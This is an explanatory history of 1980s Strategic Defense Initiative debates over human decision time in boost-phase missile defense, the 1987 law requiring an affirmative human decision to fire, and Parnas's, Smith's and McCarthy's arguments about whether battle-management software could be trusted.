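Ornstein, Smith and Suchman concluded that the danger was "a profoundly human political problem" that earlier technology had helped create and new technology would not solve. They did not describe a political solution, and until someone found one, both countries would go on running warning systems with faults that engineers could at least reduce. NORAD responded to the alarm of November 1979 with a $16 million test bed, a separate installation where programmers could test new software on realistic data without affecting the live system.

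## Who would decide to fire when there were only minutes?

Officers took up to six minutes to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979. The SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, finished its boost phase in five minutes, and other missiles burned out much sooner.

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, worked out the timing for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) was pessimistic about SDI's prospects, and SDI's supporters attacked the paper. *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, treats Carter's paper as a reason to doubt OTA's reliability. The burn times and speeds are harder to dispute than Carter's conclusions because they come from missile designs and simple arithmetic.

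### The time budget

The last few seconds of thrust give a missile's warheads the speed they need to reach the United States. A hit at any moment before the engines stop therefore makes them fall far short, and the defense can use the whole burn time. In that time it has to detect and track the missile, decide to fire, and get a weapon to the target:

*time to decide = burn time − detection and tracking − weapon travel*

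One of Carter's examples is a small rocket that leaves a satellite 400 kilometers up and flies at 5 kilometers a second. If we assume that the sensors need 30 seconds to detect and track the missiles, and that the nearest satellite is 1,000 kilometers from the target, the rocket needs another 200 seconds to reach it. An SS-18's engines burn for 300 seconds, so that leaves 70 seconds for a decision.

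The American MX missile used solid fuel and burned out in 180 seconds, and Carter expected the next Soviet missiles to use solid fuel too. Against such a missile, the same rocket would have to launch 20 seconds before the missile did. A missile designed to burn fast would burn out in about 50 seconds, below 100 kilometers. Even a rocket directly above it would need 60 seconds to come down that far.

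| Seconds | SS-18 | MX-type missile | Fast-burning missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn time | 300 | 180 | 50 |
| Detection and tracking (assumed) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rocket's flight | 200, from 1,000 km away | 200, from 1,000 km away | 60, from directly above |
| Left for a decision | 70 | −50 | −40 |

High Frontier, a private plan for a space-based defense, had the same problem. In the plan's example, an interceptor leaves its satellite 53 seconds before the Soviet missile takes off. Carter remarked that the plan did not explain how the United States would know the launch time in advance.

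More satellites would give a commander more time to decide. Each second spent deciding shortens the rocket's reach by 5 kilometers, so a satellite would have to be within 450 kilometers of the target to allow one minute against an MX-type missile. Carter estimated that continuous coverage of the Soviet Union would take about 240 satellites if each could reach 1,500 kilometers, and 400 if each could reach only 1,000. But no number of satellites in that orbit would help against the fast-burning missile.

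Lasers change the calculation because a beam crosses 5,000 kilometers in about 15 milliseconds. But the beam has to stay on each missile for 1.7 seconds in Carter's example, so a laser with 200 seconds to work could destroy about 120 missiles. If a commander spent 60 of those seconds deciding, the laser could destroy only about 80. A laser defense would still be possible with a human decision, but more missiles would get through.

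The x-ray laser left the least time for a human decision. In this proposed weapon, a nuclear explosion would drive beams of x-rays at many missiles at once. Some planners wanted to launch it from submarines near the Soviet coast when a warning came. Carter calculated that it might reach firing position a few seconds before an MX-type missile burned out, and that requiring a human decision to launch would be enough to make the weapon fail.

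Waiting until after the boost phase would give people several more minutes to decide. In that phase, a small carrier called a bus releases the warheads one at a time, which takes an MX-type missile about 500 seconds. But an attack on the bus would miss every warhead already released, and the bus is smaller and much harder to see than the burning missile. Fast-burning designs would remove this extra time as well. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984) lists a version of the MX that would finish releasing its warheads 60 seconds after launch.

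How much this matters depends on whether the Soviet Union would build fast-burning missiles. Studies for the Defense Department found that a missile the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute if it gave up a quarter of its payload. Defenders of SDI could answer that most of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles burned slowly, and that replacing them would take years and a lot of money. Some analysts hoped a defense would push the Soviets toward small, single-warhead missiles, which they considered less destabilizing. Bethe and his co-authors expected the boost phase to last less than 100 seconds by the time a defense was ready, and concluded that the sequence from warning to firing "would have to be automated". They opposed SDI and took their burn times from Carter, so they do not independently confirm the figures.

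Carter concluded that people would have at most a minute to decide, and that the defense would probably have to activate itself. That estimate is fair for the SS-18 but generous for any faster missile. *BPI Executive Summary and Findings*, a later study for the American Physical Society, also found that boost-phase defense depends on the missile's burn time and the interceptor's speed.

### The hearing of April 1984

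Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas had asked OTA to send Carter's paper to the Foreign Relations Committee as soon as possible. It came out in April 1984. That month, the committee questioned Robert Cooper of DARPA, Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth, and General James Abrahamson about SDI, which Abrahamson ran.

The officials conceded that a boost-phase defense might have to act so fast that a computer would decide. Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth said he had not. Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the *Star Wars* films, for president. Senator Joseph Biden asked about an error that might provoke a real Soviet attack, and began by supposing that the president had made a mistake. Cooper interrupted to say that technology might make such a mistake impossible, a remark that CPSR's members later cited.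 Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that Cooper should not be running the program.

Cooper's answer addressed only Biden's concern that the computer might make a mistake, a risk that better sensors and programs could at least reduce. Tsongas objected that the decision belonged to an elected president. No improvement in the computer could resolve that objection, because even a machine that never made a mistake would still be taking the president's decision.

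He could have told Tsongas that a president does not have to decide at the last minute. Presidents can set conditions in advance or delegate to an officer, and much of the argument over SDI was about such arrangements.

### Where to put the decision

There were four main ways to combine a person with a defense that had to act within a minute or two.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | Main risk |
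|---|---|---|
| Authority given in advance | The president lets a duty officer fire under stated conditions | The conditions do not fit the case, and the officer has no time to ask |
| Arming during a crisis | Someone switches the defense on, and it then fires by itself | A false alarm sets it off when tension is highest, or a surprise attack finds it switched off |
| Approval of each engagement | Someone authorizes fire after the sensors report launches | Approval comes too late, or comes without any real check |
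| Full automation | People write the rules and leave the defense on | Nobody is in a position to stop an error |

Giving an officer authority in advance saves the time it takes to find and brief a president. But the officer still has only a minute or so to judge the warning, and probably knows less than the president about what the Soviet government is doing that day.

Perry and Adams had recommended something close to arming the defense during a crisis in their appendix to the Defense Science Board's report. This arrangement gives leaders hours to decide whether to trust the machine, but they must decide before they know what it will detect. Crises also produce misleading evidence. *Star Wars* (Rycroft, 1985), a short article by a Canadian computer consultant, retells an episode from the Suez crisis of 1956, when American commanders received four reports in one night of Soviet or Soviet-backed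 military moves. All four were wrong or had innocent explanations. An armed defense would not have fired on those reports, since none involved a missile launch, but officers who had just read them would have been more ready to believe the system's next warning.

How much control a commander has by approving each engagement depends on the size of an engagement. If the Soviet Union launched all 1,400 missiles together, a person who approved every shot would have to approve nearly five a second for five minutes. In practice the commander could only approve the start of the battle. In the first version of the shield that SDI's managers proposed to build, battle-management computers would then choose the strategy, select the targets and command the weapons to fire, according to a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment. The commander's approval would be real, but it would be a single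 judgment that an attack was under way, based on data that the same computers had assembled.

Only a defense that fired automatically had a chance against fast-burning missiles, and only if it used certain weapons. People could arm it during a crisis or leave it on permanently. SDI's defenders did not generally ask for full automation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) insists that the Pentagon had no intention of taking the decision away from people. A human commander would have to authorize the system to open fire and could also shut it down. The paper gives four or five minutes for destroying missiles in the boost phase, which is right for the SS-18, but does not explain how the commander would decide if the Soviet Union built faster-burning missiles.

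### Is firing a defense by mistake less serious?

Heritage's paper makes a better argument about the consequences of an error. A false start of the shield would do far less harm than an accidental launch of nuclear missiles, to which critics compared it. Many of the planned weapons were small interceptors that carried no explosives and destroyed their targets by colliding with them. If one flew toward the earth by mistake, it would burn up in the atmosphere. Space-based lasers could not get enough energy through the air to do much damage on the ground. The defense would waste equipment if it fired at nothing, but millions of people could die if it held back during a real attack.

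The argument is easier to judge with a little algebra. Let *F* be the harm from firing when there is no attack, *M* the harm from holding fire when there is one, and *p* the probability that the attack is real. Firing is the better choice when

*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F / (F + M)*.

If holding fire during a real attack is a thousand times worse than firing by mistake, the defense should fire whenever the probability of an attack is above about one in a thousand. Firing an offensive nuclear missile by mistake would kill millions and start a war. So it is reasonable to give a defense more freedom than an offensive weapon, as long as firing the defense by mistake would do little harm.

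Firing a missile defense by mistake could be dangerous. The x-ray laser was a nuclear bomb, and setting one off in space by accident would be hard to explain to Moscow. A sensor built to detect hot rocket exhaust might also pick out a Soviet space launch with a crew aboard. OTA's 1988 report found that most of the weapons under study would be useful against satellites before they were good enough to stop missiles. Bethe and his co-authors warned that such weapons could quickly destroy the other side's warning and communications satellites, and would force decisions "at a tempo ill suited to the speed of human judgment". If a shield misfired during a crisis and destroyed a Soviet warning satellite, Soviet officers could reasonably take it for the beginning of an attack.

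Heritage's paper covers harm to people on the ground but leaves out how the other government might react. Its argument is sound for collision weapons in peacetime but weakens as tension rises, which is when leaders would be most likely to have the defense armed.

### The law of December 1987

The U.S. Congress settled part of the question in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), which became Public Law 100-180 on 4 December 1987. Section 224 covers defenses against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. It forbids any federal agency to plan, fund or support the development of a command system that would let such a defense start firing without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

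The rule applies to planning and development, so an agency cannot build an automatic system and promise to leave it switched off. The word "affirmative" also means that the power to veto is not enough. A defense that opened fire unless an officer stopped it within 20 seconds would break the law, even if the officer was watching the whole time.

Section 224 was plausibly Congress's response to the 1984 hearing, since it meets Tsongas's objection almost exactly, but there is no proof of the link. Tsongas had left the Senate almost three years before, and the section contains no sponsor's name or statement of reasons, although Congress did write a list of findings into section 227 of the same act. The neighboring provisions suggest a wider motive. They set SDI's funding for 1988, restricted the transfer of its technology to the Soviet Union, and prohibited the deployment of an anti-missile system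 unless a law authorized it. Members who wanted to limit the program in general had reason to vote for the rule, whatever they thought about computers.

Congress left several important terms open:

- **The level of authority.** The "appropriate" person could be the president, a four-star general or the officer on duty. Section 224 does not say who chooses.
- **The timing of the decision.** A commander who approves fire after seeing a warning clearly satisfies the rule. An official might argue that arming the defense during a crisis is also an affirmative decision. The reference to initiating fire points toward a decision about firing itself, but Congress did not state how recent or specific it must be.
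- **The size of the decision.** The rule covers the start of firing. It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander could apparently approve the start of the battle and leave the choice of targets to computers.
- **Self-defense.** Carter described Soviet weapons that might orbit just 100 seconds' flight from American satellites. It is unclear whether a satellite that fires on such a weapon to protect itself is taking part in a defense "against ballistic missile threats".

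Congress also did not require that the person have enough time or information to decide well. A commander who follows an on-screen instruction and presses a button within ten seconds has literally made an affirmative human decision. The law guarantees that someone is responsible for opening fire, as Tsongas wanted, but it does much less to prevent the kind of error that worried Biden.

The law also does not give people any more time to decide. Against a missile that burns for 50 seconds, the rockets in Carter's example would fail even if they fired automatically. A fast enough laser might succeed if it fired automatically, but section 224 forbids that. Congress therefore accepted, knowingly or not, that the country might have to give up some defenses that could work only without human approval.

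Section 224 outlived SDI. It was still in an unofficial compilation of the act that the Government Publishing Office issued in February 2025, under its 1987 heading and with no amendment noted. Congress had changed the two sections before it. It rewrote section 223, which limited sharing technology with the Soviet Union, to cover Russia and the other successor states, and in January 2011 it repealed section 222, which restricted contracts with foreign firms. Because section 224 is a statute, the Pentagon cannot waive it by changing its own directives on autonomous weapons. Its wording covers any new plan to hit ballistic missiles in the boost phase.

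The Soviet Union had a different timing problem with Perimeter, a system for retaliating if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. Western writers often called it a doomsday machine. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers and engineers said that people still made the final decision to launch, though their accounts rest largely on memory. They said a crew in a protected bunker could order a launch only if the leadership had activated the system beforehand, during a crisis, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Perimeter's designers could include the crew because retaliation can wait until bombs have exploded, while a boost-phase defense has to fire before anyone has seen more than the heat of a rocket engine.

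## Why did David Parnas say missile defense software could not be trusted?

Computer programs would have had to run a missile defense battle, whoever gave the order to fire. In May 1985 the SDI Organization invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing problems of a space-based defense. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the job paid $1,000 a day. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI"), Parnas (1987) writes that officials presented the defense to him as a way out of the arms race. He resigned on 28 June, after one meeting and two weeks of writing. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* described him as the first scientist known to have quit after the SDI office hired him.

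SDI's supporters could not dismiss Parnas as easily as they could CPSR. He had advised the Navy since the early 1970s and had worked on the battle software of its A-7 attack aircraft. Wordyard (2007), a blog, calls him best known for "information hiding", a way of dividing a program into parts so that a programmer can change one without knowing how the others work inside. He said he had no political objection to SDI or to weapons in general. His politics later changed, and in an interview published as *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he called SDI's technology dangerous and said he wanted no more contracts with the American military. But his technical argument does not depend on those views. He made it in eight short essays sent with his resignation letter and published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

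Parnas wanted trustworthy software, meaning software that people have good grounds to expect to work when they need it. Such software can have minor faults, and even a perfect program is not trustworthy if nobody has good grounds to think it perfect. In a later debate at MIT, he compared this trust to a driver's confidence that the car will start, according to Bowyer (2002) in *"Star Wars" Revisited*.

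### Why software surprises its makers

Engineers can trust a bridge after a limited number of tests because its behavior is continuous: a small change in the load makes only a small change in how far the bridge bends. If it holds 10 tons and 12 tons safely, it will hold 11. Software can fail on one input even if it works on nearly identical ones. For example, a program that stores the number of objects it is tracking in ten binary digits would pass tests with 1,022 and 1,023 objects, but it may record 1,024 objects as zero.

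Testers could get around this if they could check every state of a program, but there are far too many. A state is the full set of values a program holds at a given moment. A program that tracks just 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years. Computer chips also have vast numbers of states, but engineers build them largely from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each of those circuits completely. Programs rarely contain such repetition.

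Parnas had helped invent some of the standard remedies. Programmers can divide a program into small modules and analyze each one, and they can use logic in place of the mathematics of continuous functions. He thought both helped, but a large system has many modules, and people cannot keep in mind all the conditions that arise when the modules interact. This is even harder when several computers work at once, because the order of events varies from run to run. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle launch that, despite extensive testing, did not go ahead because of an unlucky sequence of events in its computers.

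A program can have more states than anyone could check and still be trustworthy. Banks and hospitals rely on such programs, so Parnas also had to explain why people can reasonably trust them.

### How programs become reliable

Parnas argued that "programming is a trial and error craft". Programmers expect their first version to contain errors, and they spend at least as long testing and fixing a program as they did writing it. A company releases the program when its testers are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy the managers. Users then find more errors and work around them until the next version. The armed forces also fixed software after putting it into use. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam technicians left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers.

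Trust in software comes from a history of use and repair. Parnas listed six features of SDI that would prevent its software from building that history or make errors more likely.

| Feature of the system | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know the characteristics of the targets and decoys before the battle | Programmers have to build in assumptions about what a target looks like, and a wrong one may be fatal |
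| Nobody can predict which sensors, computers and communication links will survive | Known methods of coping with damage do not apply |
| Nobody can test the system realistically before using it | Errors that only a real attack would reveal stay hidden |
| The battle is too short for people to step in | Programmers cannot repair the software while it is in use |
| Every calculation has an absolute deadline, but nobody can predict the workload | Programmers cannot work out the worst case and plan a schedule for it |
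| The system combines many sensors and weapons, each with its own software, which separate teams keep changing | Errors multiply with size and with the number of connections, and become harder to fix |

The second feature rules out the usual remedy of adding spare parts. Parnas had seen software cope with damage only where designers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. An enemy attack would violate all of these conditions. If three satellites each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. But an attacker who has found a way to blind one can probably blind all three.

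Some of the six features matter more than others. Bowyer, who used the dispute to teach engineering students, reduces Parnas's case to three premises: nobody can be sure of the specification (a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do) because it depends on what the enemy does, nobody can test the system realistically, and nobody can repair it during an attack. Bowyer adds that Parnas explicitly said at MIT that his argument did not depend on the size of the software. Many of Parnas's opponents nevertheless responded as if it depended on size.

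### How many tests would be enough?

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not part of Parnas's essays, shows how much evidence trust requires. Suppose a defense fails in a fraction *p* of attacks, and each test is an independent trial of the kind of attack it will really face. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* if a system that failed that often would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test:

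*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

About 300 realistic attacks without a failure would therefore support a claim that the shield fails less than once in 100 times. SDI could not have been tested in even one realistic attack. With *n* = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1 whatever the failure rate, so the test record would be equally consistent with a system that always works and one that never works.

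If the shield failed on its 200th test, fixing the fault would produce a new program that might contain a new error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that programmers can be confident in such a fix only after the program has run for a long time without failing. They also found that further testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed first. In one command-and-control system, running the software nearly 12 times as long in testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

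Besides relying on tests, engineers trust a new product because it resembles old ones that worked, or because they understand its design. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that this additional evidence can support only modest claims about new and complex software. Parnas made a similar point about SDI from his own experience. Since the late 1970s he had led a Navy project to rewrite existing aircraft software with the best methods that academics had proposed. The Navy expected it to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. He found that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built a similar system before, which nobody had done for SDI's battle management.

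Commander James Offutt of the SDI office answered that the program existed to find new methods. According to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), he agreed it was "probably true" that current techniques would not produce reliable software, but he was convinced that computer simulations could provide realistic tests. That was a reasonable position for someone running a research program, but he still had to show how anyone would know the simulations were realistic.

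### Three proposed shortcuts

Some officials hoped that machines would take over the programming. "A human programmer can't do this," said Major Simon Worden of the SDI office, according to a *Technology Review* article excerpted in the online digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985). Worden expected artificial intelligence to write and debug the software. Parnas devoted separate essays to artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proof.

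Parnas wrote that artificial intelligence meant different things to different researchers. Some applied the name to any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. He admired some of that work but found no common technique in it that SDI could borrow. Others meant programs built from experts' rules, including expert systems, and he considered those dangerous. The rules people give are often inconsistent or incomplete, and programmers add a new one whenever the old ones miss a case, until nobody can predict what the program will do. He had read that even XCON, the famous program for configuring computers, had become a "maintenance nightmare". SDI also lacked experts to copy. Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, much as General Cushman had doubted that anyone was an expert in modern war.

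Parnas's objection to rule-based programs is strong, and the brittleness of expert systems supports it. It does not apply directly to a program that learns from examples, but such a program would have had its own difficulty with SDI because nobody had examples of a real attack to train it on.

**Automatic programming** meant people would write a specification and a computer would turn it into a program. Parnas had heard this promise throughout his career. In the 1940s the term referred to software that punched the right holes in paper tape for the programmer, and later to translating languages such as FORTRAN into machine instructions. Each advance spared programmers some detail and some errors. But people also make mistakes in specifications, and a program generated from a wrong specification would be wrong too. For SDI, people lacked the information to write a specification they could trust.

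The third proposal was verification, which means showing that a program meets its specification, in this case by mathematical proof. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, so it seems to avoid the problem of too many states. Parnas gave several reasons why it would not rescue SDI:

- The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while SDI's planners expected some 10 million.
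- Most practical techniques applied to programs that do one thing at a time.
- In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it made very unrealistic assumptions.
- Long proofs contain errors as well, and nobody but their authors would read them.
- Even a flawless proof would show only that the program met a specification which might itself be wrong.

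DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had made a similar point about readers in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process and that program verification was bound to fail because it lacked one. Richard Lipton later sat on the SDI panel that Parnas left. Verification has since advanced a great deal, and better tools could shorten most of the list, but no improvement in proof techniques would remove the last item.

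### What a proof leaves out

Brian Smith of CPSR explained that last problem most fully in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which he wrote for a conference on accidental nuclear war that opened in Budapest on the day Parnas resigned. Smith distinguished the program, the model and the world. The model is the designers' simplified picture of the world, and they write both the program and its specification in terms of it. A proof that the program agrees with its specification therefore does not show that the model fits the world.

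Writing down what you want is hard even in arithmetic. Smith imagined a program that splits a number into two factors, with the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification because nobody thought to exclude 1. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

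The warning system that mistook the moonrise of 1960 for an attack did so because its designers had not included lunar echoes in their model. Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have exposed the problem. The simulations that Offutt trusted have the same weakness, because a simulator is also built on a model. If its designers have not thought of the moon, it will never produce a lunar echo, and the warning system can pass a million simulated tests without ever facing one. Three hundred simulated attacks would justify 95 percent confidence only about attacks like those in the simulator, and the enemy would have every reason to attack differently.

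Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied aircraft accidents, thought that Smith had overstated his case. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) argued that some descriptions leave things out without distorting anything. A count of five oranges in a bowl ignores their color but is still exactly right. Where a system's task is mathematical, a proof can therefore show that the system does what users want, provided the hardware works. Ladkin also said he would sleep more easily if someone could prove warning systems correct. But he agreed that the requirements are the weak point, and wrote that almost everyone in the field already accepted that a proof does not guarantee that a system does what people intend. His correction matters more for a calculator than for SDI, which had to recognize unfamiliar objects that an enemy had designed to mislead it. Later experience with accidents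 also supports Smith. Software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

Smith acknowledged that his reasoning applies to people too. Human beings also think in simplified models, and a person with a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer would. He suggested that treaties might slow the weapons down. He did not claim that software based on models is useless, since all software is based on models. People usually accept a program after it has worked for a substantial time in its real setting, where they can correct the model. Smith and Parnas used different arguments but identified the same problem, which was that SDI's software would never have had that time.

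### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy of Stanford was the most eminent computer scientist to object. He had helped found artificial intelligence and had originated some of the main methods for proving programs correct. In August 1985 he drafted a *Statement on SDI*, which denied that computer science sets any limit on how many correct lines of code people can write. He argued that large projects had succeeded or failed depending on planning, management and money. He suspected SDI's opponents of exaggerating their authority to support a political cause.

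McCarthy's (1985) main example was the telephone network. In a letter drafted on 31 July, he wrote that AT&T's program for electronic switching had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with at most 10 million lines and an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI. He wrote that AT&T's program had worked from the moment it was turned on, although nobody had tested it "in battle". For SDI, he proposed proving parts of the program correct and simulating attacks more demanding than a real one. In his working notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he added that the requirements were still unknown, so nobody could yet say how large or difficult the program would be.

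Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticized essays he had not read. Parnas said he had never claimed that nobody could write the program, only "that we cannot know that the program has been debugged". The distinction is fair, but Parnas had blurred it himself by writing in the introduction to the essays that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". McCarthy was also answering Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, who had told the journal *Science* that there was no prospect of writing 10 million correct lines in the foreseeable future. McCarthy had a good case against Ralston, but the possibility that a correct program exists does not answer Parnas's narrower claim, because the government would still have to know that it had one.

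McCarthy's remark about unknown requirements also supports Parnas's argument more than the case for SDI. The unknowns are a good reason not to declare the project impossible, but they included what an enemy would do on the day of the battle, which further research could not settle in advance.

The telephone example is good evidence that large software can work well, though McCarthy's figures need some care, since his notes put the same program at "about" 10 million instructions. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, made a more careful version of the argument to a Senate subcommittee that December, saying that critics were wrong to demand perfect software because the telephone network as a whole was more reliable than its parts. Parnas replied that the network had been used extensively and had no enemy trying to make it fail (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star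 Wars' Plan*).

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much confidence one such success could justify. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*, or two in three after one success. The formula assumes that the next project is similar to the earlier ones, and SDI was not. Bowyer compares SDI with five other systems on six properties that make software hard to design and test, such as strict time limits and an adversary who tries to fool the system. Only SDI had all six. Telephone switching fully shared just one, the need to respond in real time.

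Other examples were closer to SDI. Martin Moore, a software analyst, had written most of the central program that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral before they can reach populated areas. He pointed out in Neumann's digest that engineers could not fully test it without deliberately blowing up a missile, but he considered its risk of failure acceptably low. *What the Errors Tell Us* (2019) recounts how the Apollo moon landing software had to work the first time and did, even though the computer became overloaded just before touchdown. These cases refute the slogan that no program works the first time, which the physicist Herbert Lin had offered as the basic lesson of software. They are weaker evidence about SDI, because the Cape Canaveral engineers knew their rockets and no enemy was trying to deceive the Apollo software. The Apollo astronauts and Mission Control could also respond to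 the computer's alarms.

How much SDI had to be trusted depended on its purpose. Reagan had asked for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that a country with an untrusted shield would still have to deter attack by threatening retaliation, so the shield would not achieve that goal. McCarthy wrote in his notes that a defense need not be perfect to deter. He had a point, because even if Americans could not be sure that the software would work, Soviet planners could not be sure that it would fail. Parnas's argument is much stronger against a shield meant to replace deterrence than against one meant only to make an attacker less certain of success.

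The panel that Parnas had left conceded more to him than McCarthy did. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August 1985, wrote in Neumann's digest that they agreed with Parnas that nobody could produce the software for the Fletcher report's design with existing techniques. They also agreed that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and proofs would not solve the problem, even in combination. But they thought they might be able to change the problem, and they asked Horning what would happen if the whole defense were designed around the needs of the software.

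## Could a decentralized missile defense have been trusted, and what became of it?

The panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, answered Horning's question in December 1985. It had met for 17 days that summer under Danny Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. Its members included Richard Lipton of Princeton and Charles Seitz of Caltech, who had invented an early parallel computer. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concludes that the United States could write the battle-management software with technology it could develop "within the next several years", as long as it designed the defense to suit the software. If engineers chose the sensors and weapons first, they might be unable to make the software reliable "at any cost".

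### How the Eastport design would work

Contractors had already sketched possible designs for the SDI office, and those who briefed the Eastport group had started with the sensors and weapons. They expected battle management to take less than 5 percent of the total cost. They had copied its structure from an example in the Fletcher study, in which every sensor and weapon could draw on a single database that tracked every object in the battle. Fletcher's panel had used this ideal to estimate how much computing a defense would need, and had cautioned that it was not a design manual. The Eastport group thought the software for such a system would be too complicated to write and impossible to test adequately.

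The group proposed a hierarchy like a military chain of command. Small "battle groups" of satellites would do most of the work, and satellites would pass from one group to another as they moved around the earth. After a launch, the defense would go through roughly these steps:

1. The satellites nearest the launch site combine their measurements about every hundredth of a second to locate each missile.
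2. Each battle group sends a short summary upward, and a higher level combines the summaries from many groups about once a second.
3. The commander sees an overall picture of the threat and decides whether to release the weapons, either for every group or only for some.
4. Each armed satellite picks targets from what it can see nearby, without waiting for orders about individual missiles.

This works because missiles are slow compared with radio signals. Even at 7 kilometers a second, a missile moves only 70 meters in a hundredth of a second, so neighboring satellites can keep their measurements up to date. A satellite does not immediately need details about missiles it cannot reach, so the slower exchange between distant groups does little harm.

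A decentralized defense wastes some ammunition because satellites that choose their own targets sometimes fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, the satellites needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense to destroy the same number of missiles.

In a simplified example, ten satellites carry ten rockets each, every rocket hits its target, and 80 missiles are rising. Under central control, one computer assigns a rocket to each missile and keeps 20 in reserve. If the satellites act independently, they need 96 rockets to destroy all 80 missiles.

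| What fails | Missiles destroyed under central control | Missiles destroyed by independent satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 |
| One satellite | 80 | 75 |
| The central computer | 0 | 80, since there is no central computer |
| The program in every satellite | 0 | 0 |

The central computer handles the loss of a satellite better because it can reassign the targets without duplicating shots. But if the computer itself fails, the whole defense fails. With independent satellites, the defense loses no more than five missiles to any single breakdown. To guard against the failure in the last row, the panel wanted different companies to build the satellites and write their programs, so that the satellites would be unlikely to share an error.

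The figure of 20 percent depends on how the satellites choose their targets. If each of the ten picked its ten targets at random, a missile would escape any one satellite seven times out of eight, and together they would destroy only about 59 of the 80. To do as well as the panel's simulations, the satellites need a way to avoid one another's targets, which takes a light form of coordination, such as a rule that every satellite follows of firing at the nearest missiles first.

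### What the design was supposed to gain

The main attraction of a decentralized defense was that engineers could test it. No country can rehearse a nuclear war, but planners trust their own missiles because each one flies independently. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80 percent to do so in a real attack. The panel argued that if satellites or battle groups were just as independent, engineers could test a few of them and infer how the full defense would perform.

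The group accepted that software of this size would contain errors and looked for ways to limit the damage. For instance, a computer could report how closely its sensors agreed. A count of 600 launches, give or take 4, would be good grounds for activating the defense. A count of 600, give or take 400, would be a sign to the commander that something was wrong, a warning that would have been useful at SAC in June 1980.

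Even a decentralized defense would need some global coordination in midcourse, the 20 to 30 minutes when warheads coast through space. It would have to use information from all over the world to work out where the warheads were heading and thin out any concentration before it overwhelmed the last line of defense. The panel considered this worth the trouble but admitted that engineers could test the software only by simulation. So the problem that Parnas and Smith had raised, that a simulator contains only what its designers thought of, remained for one of the most demanding parts of the battle.

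The panel based its confidence more on judgment than on evidence. It wrote that experts can predict fairly accurately whether software is feasible only when they have built something quite similar, and nobody had built anything similar to SDI. It therefore recommended building several prototypes, each starting with about 25 person-years of work. It also warned that a much larger system could run into entirely new problems.

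### The debate at MIT

Parnas and the panel debated publicly at MIT in the fall of 1985, at an event organized by CPSR's Boston chapter. Seitz and Cohen argued that the software was feasible. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, was on Parnas's side. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, began by describing the planned defense. When he said that it would maintain "a consistent, distributed database", some of the audience laughed, because it is very hard to keep separate copies of fast-changing data identical. The Eastport design did not require such a database.

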